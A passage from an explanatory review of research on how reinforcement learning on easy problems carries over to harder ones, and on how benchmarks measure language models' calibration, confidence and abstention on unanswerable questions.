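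Their uncertainties also don't account for the choice of 80 problems. They generated 100 attempts at each problem and repeatedly resampled those attempts, so a figure such as ±1.4 points reflects only random variation in the model's attempts. The difference between gains of 14.7 and 16.5 points is therefore too small to interpret. The easy tier isn't a pure test set either, because they kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, and their training curves suggest that this score came from the easy tier.

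The difficulty labels also have flaws. Within the easy tier, the model did best on postgraduate topics before and after reinforcement learning, and at the start it did worst on advanced undergraduate ones. Woodward and colleagues suspect that the models writing the problems compensated for an advanced subject by asking for very simple reasoning. After the reinforcement learning, they also found that the notes on notation in some problems gave away much of the method. When they corrected the notes, the trained model's validation score fell from about 60% to 54%.

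Still, the medium-tier gain is large, and it probably comes from better recall of facts. Woodward and colleagues used another language model to sort the mistakes in wrong answers to the 20 problems on which the model improved most. After reinforcement learning, wrong answers contained 37% fewer factual errors each, such as misremembered physics, but about as many mathematical errors as before. Facts learned on easy problems should help on medium ones because the topics are the same. They would help less with a long derivation, where a single algebra mistake can make the answer wrong.

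### Problems the model never solves

A floor can stop a model from learning as well as hide what it has learned. Woodward and colleagues used a common form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the weight that each attempt receives in the update, called its advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

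where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation. If 8 of 32 attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 32 are wrong, every reward equals the average, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries gets no useful signal from 97% of such groups.

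Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a way around this for some problems. They turned the old computer game Manufactoria, in which players build factories that sort robots by strips of coloured tape, into a small programming language that no model had seen. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only tapes containing a given pattern of colours. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each, and ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help.

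So Sun and colleagues first rewarded the model for each test case that its factory passed, even if it failed others. The share of fully correct solutions stayed below 1%. The team then switched back to rewarding only fully correct solutions. The share stayed below 1% for about 450 more training steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

A developer who tested this model after 400 of those steps would have reported that training had no effect. The same method failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where the score stayed at zero throughout. In both families, the partial-credit score rose for a while and then levelled off, so even that score would have poorly predicted which family the model was about to master.

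Sun and colleagues argue that evaluators should track the problems a strong starting model never solves as a separate group, because an average over many easier problems hides them. If a test has 1,000 problems and the starting model never solves 50 of them, learning to solve 20 of those 50 raises the overall score by only 2 percentage points. A small loss on other problems could cancel out that gain.

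The separate group of "never solved" problems can include some that the model failed only by chance. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving any problem on a test, and a developer puts every problem it fails on one attempt into this group. On a second attempt, the model will solve about 20% of the group without any training. Using many attempts, as Sun and colleagues did, makes this much less of a problem. It also helps to run the starting model again on the chosen group and compare the trained model with that new score.

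Problems of similar difficulty can differ greatly in how well they prepare a model for other problems. Before the tape-pattern puzzles, Sun and colleagues gave two copies of the model different families of practice problems that were about equally hard. The copy that practised matching patterns went on to master nearly all the target puzzles, while the copy that practised treating the colours as digits and comparing numbers never got beyond a low score. The distance between a training tier and a test tier therefore depends on more than difficulty, and a single difficulty score can't fully measure it.

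### Holding out the top level or a whole task

Sun and colleagues also tested how much training on easier problems helps with harder ones when the model can make some progress from the start. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, using only basic scenes from six families, and tested it on harder ones. Before training, it rarely solved any of the harder scenes. After training, its scores were lower at each higher level of difficulty.

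| Level | Share of scenes solved after training |
|---|---|
| Basic (the training level) | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | below 10% |

The model also solved 60–70% of scenes that combined two skills it had practised separately, such as a rotating box that also moves. It solved almost none of the scenes that needed a different kind of idea, such as finding a starting position from which the ball repeats its path forever. A hard tier made of longer or more crowded scenes would therefore make the model look much better than one made of scenes that need new ideas.

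In *PAC*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on simple, medium and hard versions of three puzzles: an arithmetic game, a logic puzzle and a task of finding the rule that turns one string of symbols into another. They kept only the "extremely hard" versions out of training. Their method, also called PAC, chooses which kind of problem a model should practise next. Two earlier methods, SEC and DUMP, favour problems that cause large updates to the model. PAC also checks whether the model's rewards on those problems have been rising.

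| How the next problems are chosen | Simple | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.7% | 47.9% | 40.9% | 25.5% |
| SEC | 64.3% | 48.8% | 41.3% | 26.7% |
| DUMP | 73.2% | 55.8% | 41.2% | 25.5% |
| PAC | 73.4% | 55.2% | 46.6% | 30.2% |

DUMP beats random choice by 9.5 points on simple puzzles but doesn't beat it on extremely hard ones. Someone who checked only the simple and medium levels would think DUMP and PAC were equally good. But they differ by almost 5 points on the held-out level, and no floor effect exaggerates or hides that difference.

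However, Yu and colleagues compare trained models only with one another and don't report scores for the model before training. Their table is evidence that PAC carries over to the top level better than its rivals, but it doesn't show how much any of them carries over. The top level may also have influenced the choice of settings. PAC looks back over a fixed number of recent training steps, and its standard setting of 16 was the best of six that Yu and colleagues tried on the extremely hard puzzles, though they say they did not tune such settings to the validation tests.

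Developers can also hold out a whole kind of task. In *MindTopo*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote visual puzzles about how things connect, enclose and tangle. They used GRPO to train a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on easy reasoning puzzles of four kinds and tested it on a fifth kind, leaving out each kind in turn.

| Puzzle | Before | After training on the other four | After training that included it |
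|---|---|---|---|
| Which points of a maze connect? | 9.2% | 8.2% | 10.1% |
| Which parts of a piece of furniture come apart? | 32.1% | 31.3% | 38.5% |
| Which sheep are inside the fence? | 9.4% | 8.9% | 25.3% |
| Is the rope really knotted or linked? | 11.2% | 15.5% | 42.7% |
| In what order are the beads on a string? | 9.3% | 26.5% | 34.7% |

When left out of training, the bead puzzle kept about two-thirds of the gain, the knot puzzle kept about a seventh, and the others kept none. The small drops may be noise. A team that left out only one puzzle could have reported broad transfer or none, depending on whether it chose the bead puzzle or the sheep puzzle. Ge and colleagues did better by leaving out each of the five in turn, but this is expensive because it takes five training runs. A team that can afford only one run should at least hold out several different tasks.

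Some of the bead gain may not come from better visual reasoning. A small model can lose marks by giving answers in an unusable form, and practice on any puzzle might correct that. One of Ge and colleagues' planning tasks also shows a floor effect. The model had to rotate pieces of pipe until they all connected, and it scored 0% both before training and after every kind of training, so we can't tell from the scores whether it learned anything useful about pipes.

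### When hard practice beats easy practice

In some experiments, training on many easy problems works worse than training on a few hard ones. In *Chart-RL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer questions about charts. One training set had 6,200 charts with simple questions, such as reading off one value, and the other had 448 charts with questions that needed several steps. They report that a model trained on ten of the complex examples did significantly better than one trained on more than 6,000 simple ones.

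Difficulty may not be the only cause of this result. The simple and complex charts came from different collections, PlotQA and CharXiv, so they probably differed in appearance and wording too. The complex examples also more closely resemble one of the main tests, MultiChartQA, which asks for reasoning across several charts. The simple questions may also have been so easy that the model got nearly every attempt right. Under GRPO, a model learns little from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong.

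That last explanation could also fit a result that Kordi and colleagues describe. Pikus and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO worked best on the examples that were hardest for their models. The explanation suggests that the most useful practice problems are ones a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, wherever they fall on a difficulty scale meant for people. "Easy" physics was in that range for Woodward and colleagues' model, which scored 39.4%, but reading a single value may not have been for the chart model.

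### Does the training method explain the disagreement?

Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and found little transfer, while most of the reinforcement-learning experiments found some. This may be because reinforcement learning teaches general skills and supervised training teaches narrow ones, but these results don't establish that.

A comparison by Zhang and colleagues seems at first to support this. They trained copies of their chart model in three ways on the same 448 complex charts, then tested the copies on two other collections.

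| Training | MultiChartQA | ChartInsights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 36.4% |
| Supervised, without worked reasoning | 32.9% | 34.7% |
| Supervised, with worked reasoning | 39.1% | 40.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.1% | 40.6% |

Ordinary supervised training lowered both scores, though the drop on MultiChartQA could be due to chance. But when the training answers included reasoning written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, supervised training came within 0.3 points of reinforcement learning on ChartInsights. So much of the difference between the two methods seems to come from what the training answers contain. This may matter for Kordi and colleagues' experiment, because the stored answer to a multiple-choice question can be little more than a letter.

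The physics experiment is the fairest comparison, because Woodward and colleagues trained both copies of the model on the same easy problems. Supervised training did slightly better than reinforcement learning on the easy and medium tiers. The supervised copy scored 45.4% on the medium tier, above the 40.0% the model reached after supervised training on medium problems, so supervised training can carry over to harder problems of the same kind. Reinforcement learning did better by 2.4 to 5.5 points on all three sets of problems written by people, so its advantage was on problems from a different source rather than on a harder tier.

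One plausible reason is that GRPO reinforces solutions the model could already produce, while supervised training has it imitate a teacher whose style may not suit it. Woodward and colleagues point out that, for right answers, a GRPO update is much like supervised training on the model's own successes. The update also makes the model's failures less likely. When Woodward and colleagues tried three teachers separately, the easy-tier score ranged from 47.3% to 58.4%, a spread at least as wide as the gap between the two methods. The best results came from the teacher that was weakest at the physics but closest to the student in style.

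The training method therefore explains at most part of the disagreement. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning or supervised training with full worked solutions on Kordi and colleagues' ten bins, so it's unclear whether generalization fades between distant bins because of the questions or because of how the models learned. It is also unclear why training on hard questions damaged performance on easy ones in BBH. Faulty answers in the hardest bins could do that, as could many passes over a small and unusual set of questions. Retraining after experts had checked the answers would help to separate these two causes.

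The physics and bouncing-ball experiments, like Kordi and colleagues' work, show that scores can improve a lot on a tier just above the training level while barely moving on one further up. The arithmetic company should therefore hold out four-step and six-step problems as well as eight-step ones, so that it can see where the gain stops instead of guessing from a single distant tier. It would still need its confidence test, because all of these comparisons measure only whether answers are right.

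## Measurement studies: how a model's knowledge of its own limits is tested

Training can raise the number of problems a model solves without making it better at noticing the ones it gets wrong. To test whether a model notices its errors, researchers usually ask it many questions, record how sure it is of each answer, and compare that confidence with whether the answer is correct. The choice of score matters because some popular scores improve whenever accuracy does. Researchers also disagree about whether a good score means a model knows its own limits or only that it can tell which questions are hard.

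### Judging an answer and acting on the judgement

In 1990 the psychologists Nelson and Narens divided metacognition into monitoring (judging one's own thinking) and control (acting on that judgement). The arithmetic company's model is monitoring when it reports 30% confidence in a sum, and exercising control when it then redoes the sum, requests a hint or declines to answer.

One can fail without the other. A model might give low confidence to most of its wrong answers and submit them all anyway. Another might decline a third of all questions at random, which looks cautious but removes right answers as readily as wrong ones. Stated confidence alone would not reveal the first model's problem, and a simple count of refusals would not reveal the second's. A metacognition battery, meaning a group of tests, should therefore cover both monitoring and control. (AbstentionBench, which tests whether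 models decline unanswerable questions, is mainly about control.)

### Three scores for stated confidence

Suppose a model answers $N$ questions. Let $c_i$ be its confidence in answer $i$, from 0 to 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error turns calibration into a single number. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, then compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

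$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. If a model is right on 60% of the answers to which it assigned 80% confidence, that bin is off by 20 percentage points.

The Brier score averages the squared distance between confidence and result, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i-y_i)^2$$

The third score is the pair-counting measure of discrimination from the arithmetic company's table. As a formula that counts ties as half, it is

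$$\text{AUROC}=P(c_{\text{right}}>c_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}}=c_{\text{wrong}})$$

The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For every possible confidence cut-off, the curve plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve equals the pair probability, which is 50% if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 100% if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

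Another example is a model that outputs "80%" after every answer. It is right 60% of the time before training and 80% of the time afterwards. For comparison, the last row of the table describes a model that outputs "90%" on half of the questions and "30%" on the other half, and is right exactly that often in each half.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
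| Always says 80%, before training | 60% | 20 points | 0.28 | 50% |
| Always says 80%, after training | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 50% |
| Says 90% or 30% | 60% | 0 | 0.15 | 81% |

Training has apparently made the first model perfectly calibrated, but it still reports the same confidence after every answer. A user with time to check a fifth of its sums wouldn't know which ones to check. The last model is less accurate, but its user would know to start with the answers it rated at 30%.

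The Brier score, where lower is better, also improves when only accuracy has changed. In 1973 Murphy split it into three parts: a penalty for poor calibration, plus accuracy times one minus accuracy, minus a reward for separating right answers from wrong ones. If the model always says 80% and training raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%, its score falls from $0.04+0.24-0=0.28$ to $0+0.16-0=0.16$. The reward is zero both times. A developer who reports only calibration error or the Brier score could therefore mistake better arithmetic for better self-knowledge.

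### Better doubt or fewer errors?

AUROC avoids this problem, but it can rise even when a model's confidence hasn't changed on any question. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, all with 90% confidence. Of its 40 errors, it rates 20 at 90% and 20 at 50%, so its AUROC is 75%. Training then fixes 15 of the errors rated at 90% and changes nothing else. The AUROC rises to 90% because fewer errors now have the same confidence as the correct answers.

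Real models show both kinds of improvement. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) collected answers and stated confidence from 33 models on up to 1,500 questions each from the general-knowledge test MMLU. AUROC rose from 56.5% for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 77.1% for Gemma 4 31B, and from 70.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to 79.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. To find out why, Cacioli looked at how each newer model handled the questions that the older one had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70 out of 100.

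| Older and newer model | Confident errors | Fixed by the newer model | Change in confidence on those still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B | 321 | 82.6% | −2.7 |
| Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 | 80 | 35.0% | −7.9 |
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 | 66 | 37.9% | +0.2 |

The newer Gemma mostly stopped making the errors, but its average confidence was still 90.8 when it got a question wrong that its predecessor had got right. Opus 4.5 had lower confidence than Opus 4.1 in the errors it still made, as would be expected from better monitoring. Some drop in confidence was likely by chance, because the questions were chosen for the older model's high confidence. But the same method found no drop between Opus 4.5 and 4.7, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the 7.9-point drop.

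Psychologists control for accuracy differently, using a measure called meta-d′. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart, such as true and false statements. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce a person's observed confidence ratings if they used the evidence behind their answers perfectly. If meta-d′ divided by the actual d′ equals 1, the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence that went into the answers. A lower ratio means that some of that evidence was lost. The method depends on assumptions about how evidence is distributed and works best for choices between two options, so for open-ended arithmetic it is simpler to compare the same questions before and after training.

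### Keep the answer or withdraw it

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tests whether models act on their doubts. It adapts an experiment in which people answer questions and then decide which answers to volunteer. The battery has 524 questions on learning, attention, social understanding and other abilities. After each answer, the model must choose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it is right. The main score is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn. A model that withdraws at random scores about zero. Because withdrawal is a yes-or-no signal, its AUROC is 50% plus half this score.

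In April 2026 Cacioli reported three patterns among 20 models. Five models kept nearly all their answers, DeepSeek-R1 withdrew nearly all of its answers, and eight withdrew wrong answers noticeably more often than right ones. The others were mixed. Cacioli reported a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and monitoring, which suggests that the two are nearly unrelated, but described their rankings as largely inverted.

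The rule for "keeps nearly everything" also depends on accuracy. It applied to models that kept at least 95% of their answers, which would include a model that is right 96% of the time and withdraws every error. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in this group. It withdrew only three of its 30 wrong answers, but none of its right ones, so all three withdrawals were correct.

In November, Cacioli (2026) published a correction in *Screen Before You Interpret* that leaves out 72 badly graded free-text questions and reanalyses the other 452. These are six of the models.

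| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers withdrawn | Right answers withdrawn | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 20 | 20.0% | 0.7% | 19.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 87 | 48.3% | 37.8% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 10.0% | 0.0% | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22 | 9.1% | 2.8% | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 4.2% | 4.0% | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 100% | 94.6% | too few errors |

In the corrected results, 15 of the 20 models withdraw wrong answers measurably more often than right ones. DeepSeek-R1 withdraws almost every right answer, so its withdrawals are useless as a filter. For the remaining four, including GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Cacioli could not distinguish any gap from chance.

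Good models make too few mistakes for this kind of test. Cacioli's rule requires at least 35 errors to establish that a model keeps its wrong answers whatever happens, and a model that is right 95% of the time needs about 700 questions to make that many. Ten of the 20 models made fewer than 35 errors. When Cacioli repeatedly drew half the questions at random, only six models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time. A self-knowledge test should therefore be hard enough to produce plenty of errors, which is another reason to combine it with a hard tier.

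Games are another way to make models act on their confidence. Ackerman (2025) devised two, the Delegate Game and the Second Chance Game, in which a model does better if it can use its own confidence strategically. Cacioli summarises the results as showing that models had a limited ability to do this, which depended on the context. Games make it harder for a model to score well just by sounding cautious. But a model could score low either because it misjudged its answers or because it judged them well and played badly, so a test battery should also record stated confidence.

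### Good with one question format, poor with another

Cacioli tested how well 20 models chose which answers to withdraw and, separately, how sensible their confidence ratings were. The models' results on the two tests were unrelated (rank correlation −0.07), which suggests that self-knowledge is not a single ability.

| Model | Keep-or-withdraw battery | AUROC of stated confidence on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
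| DeepSeek-R1 | Withdrew nearly everything | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No detectable gap | 76.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | No detectable gap | 74.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Withdrew more wrong answers than right | 56.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Withdrew more wrong answers than right | 50.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Withdrew more wrong answers than right | 49.8% |

The two tests differ in both subject and format, so the comparison doesn't show which difference causes the mismatch. Either way, a developer can't use one test in place of the other. The arithmetic company should measure confidence on its own arithmetic problems and in the form its users will see.

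Self-knowledge also seems to vary by subject within MMLU. On average across the 33 models, AUROC was 75.0% on professional subjects such as law and medicine but 65.5% on formal reasoning, the lowest of six groups. But Cacioli found that an individual model's pattern across subjects hardly replicated from one half of the questions to the other. If a model's self-knowledge falls in one subject and rises in another after training, the changes may therefore be noise.

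Models' confidence ratings also cluster near the top of the scale. On MMLU, the median model gave a confidence of 90 or more for 91% of questions. A rule such as "have a person check everything below 50" would flag almost nothing, even when answers with higher ratings are more often correct.

Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, makes a similar point with one case. Oliveira gave the probe, which has 78 questions across five tasks, to eight models, and gave a shorter version to 69 people. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the eight models on one confidence task (88 out of 100) and lowest on another (41). In the second task, it answered 12 factual questions and gave a confidence of 100 for 11 of them and 95 for the other. The automatic grader marked four answers wrong. A system that sent answers to a human whenever confidence fell below 80 would have sent none of these.

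The flat confidence is more informative than the 47-point difference between the tasks. The first score comes from the correlation between confidence and correctness, and the second from a Brier score with extra penalties for confidence that hardly varies. Oliveira set the penalty thresholds after seeing the data. Without the penalties, Flash would have scored 60 instead of 41. The tasks also used different confidence scales, 1 to 10 and 0 to 100, and Dai (2026) found that changing the scale can substantially affect how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The grader marked four answers wrong, but at least one of them was right, a list of Nobel laureates that it rejected over a middle initial.

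Oliveira reports that one of the probe's five tasks met one of the two reliability standards set in advance, and the other four met neither. The human participants were a convenience sample, and 97% had at least a bachelor's degree. Oliveira had expected people with more education to score higher, but the data didn't support this. The probe is useful for finding odd behaviour that deserves a closer look, but it can't yet rank models by self-knowledge.

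### Does a model know itself, or only the questions?

The model that gives its confidence as "90%" or "30%" has an AUROC of 81%, but this score may reflect how hard the questions are rather than self-knowledge. If the questions it rates at 30% are hard for every model, its confidence would predict another model's errors just as well as its own.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether models have "individuated metacognition", by which they mean a model's ability to judge its own chances on a question, without attempting it, better than one could from a signal that all the models share. They asked 20 models to say yes or no, before trying, to whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks in general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

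A first comparison of the models' yes-or-no answers showed that, on factual questions, they largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no. Gemini models, for example, said yes more readily than others.

They then compared the models in pairs. If models A and B are about equally good, and A predicts it can answer a question while B predicts it can't, A should do better on that question if both models' predictions reflect their own strengths. Moran and Whiting measured this with a correlation called Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the more confident model always does better and 0 if there is no relationship. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 0.072 on the MATH competition problems. Among pairs with similar overall accuracy, this small relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

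A low tau could mean that the models' confidence was uninformative, so the researchers also calculated what tau would be if each model's useful knowledge were private. They shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each confidence score paired with its result, to remove whatever the models had in common. Tau was higher after the shuffle than in the real data on every benchmark except MATH. The models' confidence therefore carried information, but nearly all of it was about difficulties they shared.

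The relationship on MATH had a different explanation. When asked whether they could solve a problem, models trained to reason often started solving it, then reported how that had gone. The relationship appeared mostly in pairs where only one model had this training. Moran and Whiting don't count this as the self-knowledge they were looking for, because the model has to attempt the task to judge its chances. A user may not care about the distinction, since a warning based on a failed attempt is still useful.

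In a final comparison, they asked one typical model per benchmark (two for SQuAD) the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used its share of yes answers to predict its own results. They compared this with the average answer of all the models. The table gives the AUROC of each prediction.

| Benchmark | Model whose errors they predicted | Its own confidence | All models' pooled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
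| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 47.4% | 53.2% |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 63.0% | 74.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 63.2% | 63.0% |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 66.4% | 72.8% |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 73.1% | 75.1% |

The pooled answer did better in six of the seven rows and tied in the other. This is weaker evidence against private self-knowledge than the pairwise results, because an average of many judges usually beats any one of them, even when each judge knows something the others don't. For example, the average of 20 weather forecasts would probably beat most forecasters on the weather in their own towns.

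Moran and Whiting cite some contrary evidence from Binder and colleagues (2025), who found that models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than outside observers. Predicting one's behaviour is a different task from predicting one's errors, but the finding suggests that models can sometimes use information about themselves that others lack. Moran and Whiting's pairwise test used only one yes or no per question, which discards small differences in confidence. They also asked before the model had answered, so their result doesn't directly contradict tests such as Cacioli's, where the model judges an answer it has just given.

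Still, a high AUROC is no longer enough to show that a model has self-knowledge, because the model could achieve it by estimating which questions are difficult for language models in general. Such estimates are enough to decide which answers a person should check, but not which of two equally good models should handle a question, since both models would produce the same estimates.

The distinction is particularly important for detecting side effects of training, because training changes what the model can do. Suppose the arithmetic company's model becomes good at eight-step sums that most models fail. If its confidence reflects only general difficulty, that confidence will stay low on sums the model now gets right. The company could check for this by comparing the trained model's confidence with its results and the untrained model's results on the same questions. If the confidence predicts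 the trained model's errors no better than the untrained model's, it probably has not adjusted to the model's new ability.

### What Google DeepMind asks for

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a common plan for tests like these in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. The paper lists ten faculties that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) should have. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The paper defines metacognition as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. This definition builds on Nelson and Narens's division between monitoring and control.

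The plan calls for several tasks per faculty, with private questions and an independent audit. The tasks should differ in format because quirks in one task can artificially raise or lower a score, and Cacioli's two conflicting tests illustrate why this matters. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education should take the same tests under the same conditions. Each AI system then gets a profile of ten scores, one per faculty, showing the percentage of people it outperforms.

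Burnell and colleagues list metacognition among the areas where available benchmarks have large gaps. By their standards, the recent batteries only partly fill this one. Cacioli and Oliveira both published their questions, so developers could train on them, and Oliveira's 69 highly educated volunteers are far from representative. Human baselines also bring back the problem of differing accuracy. If people get 60% of the questions right and a model gets 95%, the model makes very few errors and they differ in kind from people's, so a difference in AUROC is hard to interpret. A developer looking for side effects needs private questions more than a human baseline, since the natural comparison is with the same model before training.

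Public competitions can produce more tests, but the results need careful checking. Cacioli wrote the 72 free-text questions for the 2026 Kaggle AGI Hackathon and later removed them from the battery's main analysis. Before each question, the model chose to answer directly for full credit if right, take a hint for half credit, or decline for quarter credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, although it was the best of the 20 models at withdrawing wrong answers. Cacioli took this as a sign that monitoring an answer and planning ahead are separate abilities.

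The payoffs may be a simpler explanation. A correct answer after a hint earns only half credit, so even if the hint guaranteed a correct answer, the model would do better to answer directly whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. A strong model facing mostly easy questions should therefore nearly always answer directly.

The grading was also unreliable. A program compared each answer's text with the key. It rejected $(1+\sqrt{5})/2$ because the key listed "golden ratio", but accepted 2.7141 where the key listed 2.7183. Cacioli found that 83 of the 168 answers marked wrong were right, and models had chosen to keep 80 of those 83. The program had therefore recorded justified confidence as overconfidence. It had also recorded 71 refusals by DeepSeek-R1 as confident wrong answers, which made the model appear more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Cacioli has withdrawn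 that finding, along with the claim that monitoring and planning ahead gave different results in 12 of the 20 models.

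## Experiments: what training on reasoning does to self-knowledge

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives a model practice at finding answers but none at noticing that a problem has no answer. Researchers have found that models trained to reason often become worse at declining such problems, although nobody set out to change that ability. Some have tried to reverse this by rewarding accurately stated confidence or appropriate refusals. This can work, but the ability is then being trained directly, so a test of it no longer measures a side effect.

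### Questions that should not get a direct answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, along with ordinary questions that it should. In one example, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give for a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The questions fall into six types.

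| Type | Problem with the question |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer |
| False premise | It assumes something untrue |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training data ended |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views or experience |
| Underspecified context | The background lacks a fact needed for the answer |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user means |

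For mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the questions themselves by taking problems from GSM8K, MMLU and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) and deleting everything before the final question.

Their main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Asking for the missing fact or pointing out the false assumption counts as abstaining. A small language model judges each reply, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The judge is told whether abstention would be appropriate, which may bias its verdicts. A model could get perfect recall by declining every question, so they also checked precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was close to 100% for most models on most datasets.

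### More right answers, fewer abstentions

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 80% | 43% |

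Recall fell by 20 percentage points in one pair and 28 in the other. Other papers often cite the average, 24 percentage points, as "24%". Relative to their starting recall, the models lost 30% and 39%. As Ravikumar (2026) notes in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, the average covers only these two pairs, which is too few to say how large the effect usually is.

The loss also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects in which reasoning models do best. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

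The models may not have lost the ability to notice a problem. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning before giving a definite final answer. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) that described when to abstain also raised recall without a significant loss of precision. This suggests that part of the damage was to control (acting on a doubt) rather than to monitoring (noticing it). Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can repair what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty.

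### Which stage of training lowers abstention?

The developers of Tülu 3 released a checkpoint after each stage of training, so Kirichenko and colleagues could test the stages separately. The stages are supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two replies, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

| After this stage | 8B model: accuracy | 8B model: recall | 70B model: accuracy | 70B model: recall |
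|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| Preference optimisation | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| RLVR | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

RLVR lowered recall by two points in the smaller model and one in the larger. Both drops fit the concern, but they are much smaller than 24 points, and an imperfect judge could produce differences as small as these. Supervised fine-tuning did more harm on questions with missing context, where recall dropped sharply, perhaps because the training data contained few of them. Recall rose elsewhere, perhaps partly because Tülu's training data included the training portion of CoCoNot, one of the test's sources.

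DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 learned to reason by imitating solutions that stronger models had written, without any reward for right answers, so the 24-point drop doesn't measure the effect of RLVR either. Examples that nearly always end in an answer could teach a model to answer everything.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) provides more direct evidence. In its experiments, standard reinforcement learning could cut a model's rate of refusing unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the lost ability, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

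### Do newer models show the same loss?

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, on questions from AbstentionBench and school mathematics problems with one number removed. The reasoning models had a wider gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained, which the paper attributes to their training in reasoning.

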